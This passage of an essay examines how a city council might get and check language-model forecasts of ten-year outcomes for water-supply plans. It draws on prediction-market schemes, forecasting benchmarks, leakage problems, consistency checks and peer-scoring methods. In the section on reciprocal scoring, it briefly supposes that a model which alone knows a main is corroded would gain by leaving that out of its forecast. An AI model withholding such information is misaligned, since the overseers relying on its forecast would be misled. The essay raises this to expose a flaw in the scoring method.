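Dynomight's 2022 essay describes such a scheme. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. Since the coin toss has nothing to do with the city's finances, traders would price plan A at 0.65 and plan B at 0.70. The drawback is that one decision in twenty is random, and Dynomight hopes NATO would not decide on a no-fly zone this way.

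Hanson suggests a less demanding variant: randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted. A commenter on his post asks whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. The city example suggests that they would. If 5 per cent of decisions to adopt plan A were overturned at random, the success rate across all cases that ended up with plan B would rise only from 0.55 to 0.56. But in the overturned cases alone, 80 per cent of the cities would have good finances, the same share as among those that went ahead with plan A. Plan B would succeed in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85 of them, compared with 0.80 for plan A, so the comparison would correctly favour plan B.

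A council can easily ask a model to suppose that a coin toss chose the plan. But if the model learned about water systems from the records of cities that chose plans for their own reasons, it may fail to apply this instruction and still answer 0.80. The council cannot easily catch the mistake by waiting for the outcome, because it will see the result of only one plan.

### A question the council could use

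Dynomight and Hanson disagree about how serious the problem is, but their examples show what a question needs to specify. The council might ask:

> Suppose a coin toss, unrelated to the city's finances or the state of its pipes, commits the council to plan A on 1 April 2027. Later councils may change the budget. Only the present council will see your forecast. What is the probability that no district loses water for more than six hours at a time before 1 April 2037, according to the regulator's records? Answer the same question for plan B, with the repair budget at its present level.

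The start date prevents the outcome from causing the choice. If the question covered cities that adopt plan A at any time in the decade, it would include some that adopted it because their pipes had already failed. Dynomight makes the same point about chief executives, whom boards often dismiss because the share price has fallen. A bet on the price in two years, conditional on a dismissal next month, avoids this problem. Fixing the date doesn't remove hidden common causes, such as the city's finances, so the question also includes the coin toss.

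The question needs to describe the alternative plan in as much detail as the preferred one. A forecast of 0.65 for plan A doesn't help the council choose until it also has a forecast for plan B, say 0.70. Without enough detail, plan B could mean anything from a well-funded repair service to almost no repairs.

Holding more things fixed helps the council only if the plan cannot affect them. The council can safely specify today's finances. But specifying the number of burst pipes in 2032 would remove much of the difference between the plans, since preventing bursts is one of the main reasons to rebuild. Dynomight gives a similar warning about controlling for a recession when judging a chief executive.

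The question must also say who makes the later decisions. In one of Dynomight's examples, people suspect that the chair of Tesla's board, Robyn Denholm, hates Elon Musk. If she fired him, traders would take it as a sign that she might later damage the company out of spite, and the expected share price could fall even if his replacement would be better. The coin toss prevents that kind of inference from the first decision, but someone still has to decide whether to fund the rebuild in 2032. If the council tells the model to assume full funding for ten years, the model will forecast the results of a plan that the council can't guarantee.

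Whether the forecast is published matters because residents who read it may use less water or oppose higher bills. The council should also say how it will judge the outcome. "Uninterrupted" could rule out even a ten-minute loss of pressure on one street, or it could allow a day without water. A faulty meter could keep either event out of the city's records.

### Forecasting its own conduct

The council might also let the model schedule repairs and run the pumps. The result would then depend partly on the model's own actions, so the model would have to predict those too.

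Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, they ran a model ten times on an ethical dilemma, with written reasoning, to see how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice without writing out any reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions also matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did.

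This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the models in these tests predicted nothing longer than a single reasoned answer, whereas the council's model would be predicting thousands of decisions in circumstances it has not seen. The city may also have replaced it with another model by 2034.

Another option is to train a separate system to predict the model's behaviour. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for two small reasoning models. Their system read one written chain of reasoning and predicted how often the model would repeat its answer if run again, and how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. These are again predictions about single answers, but the result suggests that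 a system trained for the task may predict a model's conduct better than either the model itself or a more capable model reading its reasoning.

### How people and models answer such questions

Even a well-worded question may get a poor answer, perhaps partly because it names an outcome. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, showed 30 students 45 pairs of words. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people would say the second word first on seeing the first. Their estimates averaged 49.6 per cent, while the true average was 9.4 per cent, and every student's average estimate was too high. For weakly associated pairs, about 4 per cent of people gave the second word, but the average estimate was about 62 per cent.

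Koriat and colleagues attribute part of this to the stated outcome, which draws attention to whatever in the condition supports it. Asking whether plan B will lead to an interruption brings to mind old joints and slow repair crews, while asking whether supply will hold brings to mind the spare reservoir, so both outcomes can seem likely.

The participants were people doing word association, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model's forecasts about city planning. Still, the council can easily ask about both outcomes and check that the probabilities add up to 1. This would expose some inflation, but Koriat and colleagues found the bias hard to remove by getting people to consider alternatives. A model could also give probabilities that add up to 1 but are too high for whichever outcome the council named first.

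*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on longer answers. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores. For the first, it breaks the answer into a chain of causes and effects and checks whether the text supports each link. For the second, it marks the answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score is the average of the two. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 per cent, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 51.99 per cent.

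Wang and colleagues also examined errors in answers that scored below 60. Causal gaps, where an answer states a consequence without the steps that would produce it, appeared in 49 to 70 per cent of these answers, depending on the model. Premise drift, where an answer departs from the situation in the question, appeared in 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 per cent of the other models'. In the city's case, an answer with premise drift might start by describing plan B but later include the council replacing the worst mains anyway. An overseer could spot this by reading the explanation, but would miss it if the model gave only a probability.

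The six models' causal links were also less reliable on questions about history and society than on scientific and technical ones. This is a concern for the council, because its forecast depends on later budgets and residents' reactions as well as on pipes.

None of these scores measures accuracy. The judge's marks agree fairly well with human marks (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans), but both measure the quality of the explanation. A detailed and coherent account of how plan B fails could score well even if plan B would have succeeded. A model that correctly answered only "0.70" would get zero on the first score, because its answer would contain no causal links to check.

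## How accurate are forecasts about distant outcomes?

Few researchers have collected ten-year forecasts and then waited to score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all of the answers.

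The researchers chose to ask about things that change slowly because they thought it far-fetched that anyone could name a US president 25 years ahead. In both years they asked whether each of 21 states or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. In 1997 they also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They counted anyone who had worked or written on the topic as an expert.

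The table compares the forecasters' Brier losses (lower is better) with those of a simple rule that sets every probability to the share of changes that happened in that period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests.

| Questions | Horizon | Share that happened | Simple rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
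| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both the rule and the non-experts at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 0.72 to the changes that happened and 0.09 to those that did not. On borders, expertise made no difference, and the loss grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon as it did on nuclear weapons. The forecasters' advantage over the rule fell from about a third at 10 years to about an eighth at 25.

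Both groups were fairly well calibrated: their stated probabilities typically differed from observed rates by about five percentage points. The nuclear experts did better mainly because they could more reliably tell likely cases from unlikely ones. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, compares 25-year forecasts for nuclear changes that happened with forecasts for those that did not. The chance that a change that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The paper tentatively attributes these high figures partly to most of the questions being easy and partly to the forecasters being unusually good.

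Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the hundreds of forecasts mostly measure how well people anticipated three countries. Tetlock and his colleagues use a separate set of forecasts about nuclear war to show that a single event can reverse such a ranking. The experts gave war a lower probability than the non-experts did, and because no war occurred, the experts' loss was 0.01 and the non-experts' was 0.06. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' loss would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73.

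The study gives the council some reason to hope for accurate forecasts, since water mains also deteriorate slowly and engineers know many of the causes. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that they favoured the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period. They also didn't ask anyone to predict the results of a plan that someone was deciding whether to adopt.

### Weeks and months

For language models, the evidence covers much shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from statistical series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets. In the institute's earlier analysis, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier loss of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.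 The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

AI models seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. For the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. The data therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that there is none.

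A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and on a preliminary one after about ten days. The scores behind the July claim therefore come largely from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has been extrapolating from them since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In April, Good Judgment also objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 points to 75.8 on market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system had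 overtaken the superforecasters' median on those questions too.

The market questions are a more serious problem for the council. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether they improved on it. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had convincingly beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by staying near a price that other people had worked out. There is no market for the city's water supply, so the council's model would have no such price to start from.

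AI systems have also beaten people in open competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a popular forecasting site, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building it. Contestants predicted outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the forecasts extended only four months ahead.

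A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts, told the newspaper that people still predict better than AI over periods of years. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this. The only hint that skill at short-range forecasting extends to longer periods comes from human forecasters. The same article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

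These results also don't show that models can answer the council's type of question, about what will happen if it adopts a plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

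### Training on old news

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a question set called OpenForesight from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote three questions about each article. A second discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, picked the best of the rest and removed hints to the answer. This reduced about 745,000 candidates to 52,000 questions, all resolved by April 2025. Sarfati and colleagues later used the same question set.

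They then trained Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model reads a question and some earlier news, and gives a short answer with a probability q that the answer is right. One part of its reward adapts the Brier score:

correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a probability q = p, which gives an average of p². This rewards honesty but gives little incentive to work on hard questions, because raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to the average reward. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the average to p + p², so the same improvement adds about 0.1, and stating q = p still maximizes the reward.

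This fits what Chandak and colleagues found when they tried each part alone. Rewarding only accuracy damaged the model's calibration, while rewarding only the Brier part discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions. When trained with both parts, the small model matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration on questions that resolved between May and August 2025. Its calibration also improved on general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

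The model could see news only up to one month before each question resolved, so this is mainly evidence about forecasts a month or so ahead. The researchers also report that its long-term predictions became more consistent with one another, but consistent predictions can still be wrong.

### Hiding the names

A model tested on past events may do well because it remembers them. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by disguising five real events, including an American tariff dispute and the legal fight over TikTok. They built a dated timeline of each event from news and social media, replaced every name and moved all the dates by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. They released a timeline only if none of three language models could identify the event.

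The tested models read each timeline up to one of 25 cutoff dates. They gave probabilities for some later events and predicted the dates of others, up to 90 days ahead. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 75.3 out of 100 for its probabilities and 74.6 for its dates. Simple guessing rules score about 50. The other five models averaged between 63.4 and 70.6 over the two scores. When the researchers restored the real names and dates, the probability scores rose by only one point on average, so memory seems to have helped little with these questions.

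The probability score, which the researchers call "calibration", measures the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, a penalty that rewards exaggerated probabilities. GPT-5.5's score of 75.3 therefore doesn't show whether the events it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. But the models ranked in the same order when the researchers rescored them with the Brier and logarithmic rules.

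These scores also give less weight to distant events. A question that resolves 90 days after the cutoff has about a fifth of the weight of one that resolves immediately, because the researchers consider distant questions noisier. This weighting is reasonable for a benchmark about news, but it makes the scores less informative about long plans.

### Eighty cities

The council would like a record of its model's ten-year forecasts. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of many plans like plan A, but only 70 per cent of them succeed. With n resolved forecasts, the 95 per cent margin of error around the observed success rate is about

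1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This margin shrinks to 0.1, the size of the model's error, when n is about 80. With about 80 forecasts, the council would have only a little better than an even chance of detecting the error. It would need about 140 for a four-in-five chance.

Small samples make accuracy hard to measure even for short-range forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a test in which researchers compared an AI system with market prices on 64 questions. They acknowledged that this was too few to show which was more accurate.

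The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and outcomes in the same decade rarely are. A long drought or a rise in interest rates would affect many cities together. If the outcomes of any two cities have a correlation of ρ, then n cities provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 80 cities are worth about 16. Adding more cities hardly helps, because the formula never goes above 1/0.05 = 20. To get 80 independent outcomes, the council would need cities from several different decades.

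SocietyBench has a similar limitation. Its 25,364 probability questions in each language all come from five events, and GPT-5.5's probability score ranged from 66.3 on a conflict between the United States and Iran to 81.7 on the tariff dispute. Forecasts about AI may have the same limitation. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that some experts wonder whether to count this as one large shared mistake or many separate ones.

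A model's developers would almost certainly replace it before enough of its ten-year forecasts had resolved to measure their accuracy. The record would then describe a system that nobody uses. It might help estimate the accuracy of later models, but only if accuracy carries over from one model to the next.

It may never be clear whether some forecasts were right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed old long-range predictions and found many too vague to score. It also warns that an agency may stop reliably measuring the quantity being forecast. If the regulator changes how it records interruptions in 2031, the council may be unable to tell which forecasts came true.

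### The answer in the search results

Testing a model on questions from ten years ago would avoid waiting for the outcomes, but information about those outcomes can leak into the test. Lee, Yang and colleagues describe in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) how this undermined several claims in 2024 that models were close to superforecasters in accuracy. Some researchers had used events from before the model's training data ended, so the model could recall what happened. Others had let the model search the web, and the results included documents written after the event. Some studies also had samples too small to support their conclusions.

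Limiting a search to articles from before a certain date doesn't fully keep out later information. Chandak and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues about errors in testing AI forecasters, point out that publishers update articles after the original date and that a search engine's ranking may reflect what happened later. They therefore used fixed monthly news archives.

The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues told the model writing their questions to avoid this, but more than 40 per cent of the questions they selected still revealed the answer before editing. A model they trained on unedited questions became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the hints.

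*AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system with a Brier loss of 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65 per cent of the search results. Even this small leak may matter, because a few revealed answers could account for a lead of 0.003.

Leakage is much harder to prevent over ten years, because a current model's training data covers the whole period. A disguise like SocietyBench's would help hide the city, but moving the dates by six months would not hide the decade. A model that identified the decade as the 2010s would predict a pandemic within a few years, which no forecaster in 2016 could have known was coming.

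Questions written from news articles also leave out most of what the council wants to know. A burst main that cuts off half a city will be in the news, but ten years of uninterrupted supply probably will not.

### Twenty steps

Since the council can't measure accuracy over ten years directly, it might ask the model about each step of a plan instead. Steps resolve sooner, but small errors build up. Suppose plan A has twenty steps, from securing a loan to connecting the last district, and fails if any one of them fails. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.97, the plan succeeds with probability

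0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If each step's probability is really 0.95, the plan's is 0.36 rather than slightly better than even. An error of two percentage points would look like excellent calibration on a single step, and the council would need about 460 resolved steps to detect it, using the same margin-of-error calculation as before.

Real plans often have a better chance of success than this. If the contractor notices half of the failures and fixes them in time, each step's chance of success rises from 0.97 to 0.985, and the plan's rises from 0.54 to 0.74. Steps may also succeed or fail together, for instance because one competent contractor does all the work, which would also make it more likely that all twenty succeed. The council should therefore ask about recovery and shared causes before multiplying the steps' probabilities.

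Risk builds up over time. If a plan carries a 3 per cent chance of a serious interruption each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a risk is constant, a probability of 0.2 over five years implies 0.36 over ten and 0.67 over 25. People tend to underestimate this growth. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 0.1 or more raised it by less than the formula requires for longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest.

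Errors can also build up in a model that predicts one moment at a time and uses each prediction to make the next. LeWorldModel learns to predict what a simple simulated world will look like after an action, so a planning program can try out actions before taking them. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt it and tested three trained versions, including the original developers' own, in a world where a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The least accurate version had about seven times the one-step error of the most accurate.

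The more accurate versions reached the goal more often when it was 25 frames ahead, but the least accurate version did best when it was 100 frames ahead. It reached 80 per cent of those goals within 150 steps, while the other two reached 26 and 14 per cent and finished farther from the goal than a program that moved at random.

Here, one-step accuracy clearly failed to predict success over a longer horizon, but the result doesn't show how common such failures are. Singh compared three versions in one simple environment, and trained each of his own versions only once. He also measured whether a planner reached its goal, which depends on how the planner searches as well as on the predictions. The result gives the council reason not to assume that a model with a good record on next month's pipe repairs can forecast the next ten years, but it doesn't show that better short-term forecasters make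 worse long-term ones.

Even perfect predictions may not help a system that uses them badly. For its game and robot tasks, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* gave agents an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions first. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly used it, and others tested only one possible future or overrode the result with their own confident reasoning.

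The nine models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better. Their tasks were also far shorter than a ten-year plan. The study is most relevant to a city that lets its model schedule repairs as well as forecast their results. An accurate forecast that plan B will fail is of little use if the model then keeps following the same repair schedule.

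## Which checks can expose a bad forecast before the outcome is known?

The council cannot wait ten years to score its model, but it can compare the model's answers with one another today. Suppose it asks four separate questions about plan A. The model gives a probability of 0.7 that the rebuild still has full funding at year three. It gives uninterrupted supply a probability of 0.8 with that funding and 0.3 without it. Its overall forecast must then be

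0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

If the model answers 0.75 to the fourth question, its four answers are inconsistent, so at least one is wrong, even though none looks odd on its own.

A bettor who traded at the model's prices could profit from the contradiction. The bettor sells for 75 cents a contract that pays $1 if the water supply is uninterrupted. The bettor then buys two conditional $1 contracts on the same outcome, one for 80 cents that counts only if the funding holds and one for 30 cents that counts only if it fails. The seller refunds whichever one doesn't count. The bettor also spends 35 cents on a contract that pays 50 cents if the funding holds. The bettor ends up 10 cents ahead whether or not the funding holds and whether or not the supply is interrupted.

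Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. Each of their ten checks is a rule linking the answers to related questions. The worked example above follows one of them. Another requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. A third requires an event to be no more likely than any event it implies, so ten years without an interruption cannot be more probable than five.

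Their imaginary market uses a logarithmic rule, so the profit isn't in cents. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what answers of 0.5 and 0.6 produce. The council's four answers would narrowly fail, with a profit of about 0.012. The measure is stricter when answers are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they produce a profit of about 0.057.

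### Does inconsistency predict error?

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier loss. The table gives some of the correlations, along with one for error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

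| Measure | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(first) × P(second, given first) = P(both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The rule in the worked example | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Exam errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but by this measure all ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both tasks. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they could help the council choose between two models but reveal little about whether one model's forecast for plan A is wrong.

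The failures were common. On the rule in the worked example, o1-mini failed 47 per cent of the checks from forecasting sites and 45 per cent of those from news articles. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests everything that a set of forecasts implies instead of one rule at a time, and also finds that incoherence is common and often sizable. It is worse when the questions have many logical links, even for models that do well on simpler sets. More coherent models again tend to be more accurate.

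These consistency checks can be run before the outcome is known, so they suit long-horizon forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Chandak and colleagues used these to measure how much more consistent their small model became with training.

Training for accuracy can therefore improve consistency, but it is less certain that improving consistency makes forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree better. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every question passes several of the checks, including the one in the worked example.

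Adjusting two inconsistent probabilities so that they sum to 1 may improve them very little. Suppose the model gives 0.65 for uninterrupted supply and 0.45 for an interruption, and the council takes 0.05 off each. The sum of the two Brier losses is certain to fall, but only by 0.005, from 0.325 to 0.320 if supply holds and from 0.725 to 0.720 if it fails. If supply holds, the forecast of uninterrupted supply, which is the one the council cares about, gets worse, with its loss rising from about 0.12 to 0.16. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simple corrections may make one forecast more accurate and another less accurate. It proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each number to decide which should change.

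### Milestones

The council can also ask for forecasts that will resolve soon. For plan A, these might be the probabilities that the city signs the loan by the end of 2027, that contractors finish the first trunk main by 2029 and that full funding is still in place in 2030. The council scores each forecast when its date arrives and asks the model to revise its ten-year forecast. This gives the council some evidence while it can still change course, especially if it approves the plan in stages.

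A few milestones, say six, are not enough to establish a track record. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, writes in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

The revisions may be more useful than the scores. Before 2030, the model has already forecast 0.8 if the funding holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the funding falls through and the model lowers its forecast only to 0.6, either other good news explains the difference or the 0.3 was wrong.

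In the year-three example, the model assigns probability 0.7 to its later forecast being 0.8 and probability 0.3 to its being 0.3. The probability-weighted average of those forecasts is 0.65, which is the model's forecast today. In general, today's forecast should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If the model's expected forecast for next year were 0.55, its forecast today should be 0.55 too.

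A forecaster whose beliefs drift predictably is therefore not using everything it knows. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this in language models by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, the model is probably reinforcing its first opinion instead of responding to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model that receives only its own earlier answers. Because the model gets no new evidence, its beliefs should not shift systematically. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites researchers who found violations of this kind and reduced them with further training, and it proposes its own way to test and train models for coherence without known outcomes.

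The council could easily misread a drift in forecasts for a single plan. If the risk of an interruption is a constant 3 per cent a year, the correct forecast for ten years without one starts at about 0.74. After a year without trouble it rises to 0.97⁹, or about 0.76, and it keeps rising for as long as the supply holds. This rise is correct because each year there is also a 3 per cent chance that the forecast drops to zero, which makes the expected change zero. To detect a real drift, the council would need forecasts for many plans, including those that failed.

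A model's answers also vary randomly, so a forecast that happens to be too high in March will probably fall by June even if nothing has happened. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests an AI agent's successive beliefs, corrects for this kind of noise.

The same paper uses a second test, which it takes from Augenblick and Rabin, of whether beliefs move by the right amount. A forecast of p has an uncertainty of p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. In the funding example, the average squared change in the forecast is

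0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525

The uncertainty starts at 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and falls to an average of 0.175, so the reduction is also 0.0525. For a forecaster that uses evidence correctly, movement and uncertainty reduction are always equal on average. If a model's forecasts for many plans move much more than their uncertainty falls, the model is probably overreacting to news. But a model that ignores all news and repeats 0.65 every year could pass both tests if about 65 per cent of such plans succeed.

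Milestones are least useful for detecting harm that appears late, because meeting a milestone is evidence against a harm only if that harm would have made the milestone less likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that plan A's new pipe joints have a defect that will make them fail after eight years. A sound network meets each early milestone with probability 0.95, and a defective one with probability 0.90, because the defect causes only a few extra delays. If plan A meets its first five milestones, the probability of a defect falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent. If the defect has no early effects, the probability doesn't fall at all.

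### Predicting the other panel

Some methods score a forecast against other forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other group's forecasts, and earns more the closer the prediction is. The council could use this method for both of its plans and pay the forecasters within weeks.

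The method works if forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, because they can then best match its answers by being careful themselves. But forecasters can also agree with less effort. The researchers imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, no one can gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to the same answer, only the first option remains stable.

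Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. An engineer who alone knows that a main is corroded can expect a better score by leaving this out of the forecast, because the other group won't have allowed for it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that people can find the fact. If only the model has worked out that the main is corroded, reciprocal scoring gives it a reason to leave that out of its forecast.

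In the first study, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date a few weeks away. The researchers offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that accuracy would not count. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the group working for Brier scores did slightly better than the group working to match the panel.

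But the superforecasters on that panel were competing to predict real outcomes accurately. The study therefore shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel with reason to be accurate, but it doesn't test two groups that can only try to match each other.

In the second study, agreement between two teams of forecasters did not expose large errors in their forecasts. In August 2020, the teams, each made up of a dozen proven forecasters, predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. They ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

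The forecasts may still have been useful for choosing a policy, which depends more on their ranking of policies than on the totals. Later research partly supports that ranking: like the forecasts, it found that banning large gatherings had little effect, but it gave weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the teams considered the best single policy. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was small.

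In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

A council could replace the panels with language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scored answers from three sizes of Llama 3.1 using peer prediction, a family of methods that score people or models against one another. Larger models scored higher across 85 subject areas, and scores rose with accuracy. But two models trained on much the same text may share a mistake about old pipes, and each would then earn a reward for predicting the other's mistake.

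### The last forecast as the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters take turns. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts and adds a new one. After each turn, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the final forecast then stands in for the outcome. Forecasters receive a payment for improving on the forecast before theirs, except for the last few, who get a flat fee. If q is a forecaster's probability, q₀ the one before it and r the final one, the payment is

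r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

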